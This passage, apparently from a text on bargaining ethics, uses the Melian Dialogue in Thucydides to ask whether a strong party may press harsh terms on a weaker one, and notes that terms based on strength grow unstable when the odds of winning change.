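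The strong party can also point out that the weak usually suffer most if talks fail. Thucydides describes how Athens demanded in 416 BC that the small island of Melos submit and pay tribute. The Athenians refused to argue about justice, which they said was a question only between equals in power. The Melians refused, and after winning the siege that followed, Athens killed the men and enslaved the women and children. Paying tribute would have been far better for the Melians.

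This argument gives people in the Melians' position a strong reason to consider bad terms, but it does not show that Athens was entitled to demand them. Athens itself created the danger that made submission look prudent. The argument is better when the strong party did not create the danger, or when a mediator uses it to advise the weaker side honestly about its prospects.

Terms that follow strength can be unstable too, because the odds can change. If A's chance of winning in the running example falls from 0.8 to 0.6, B has a reason to attack under an 80–20 division but not under a 70–30 one.
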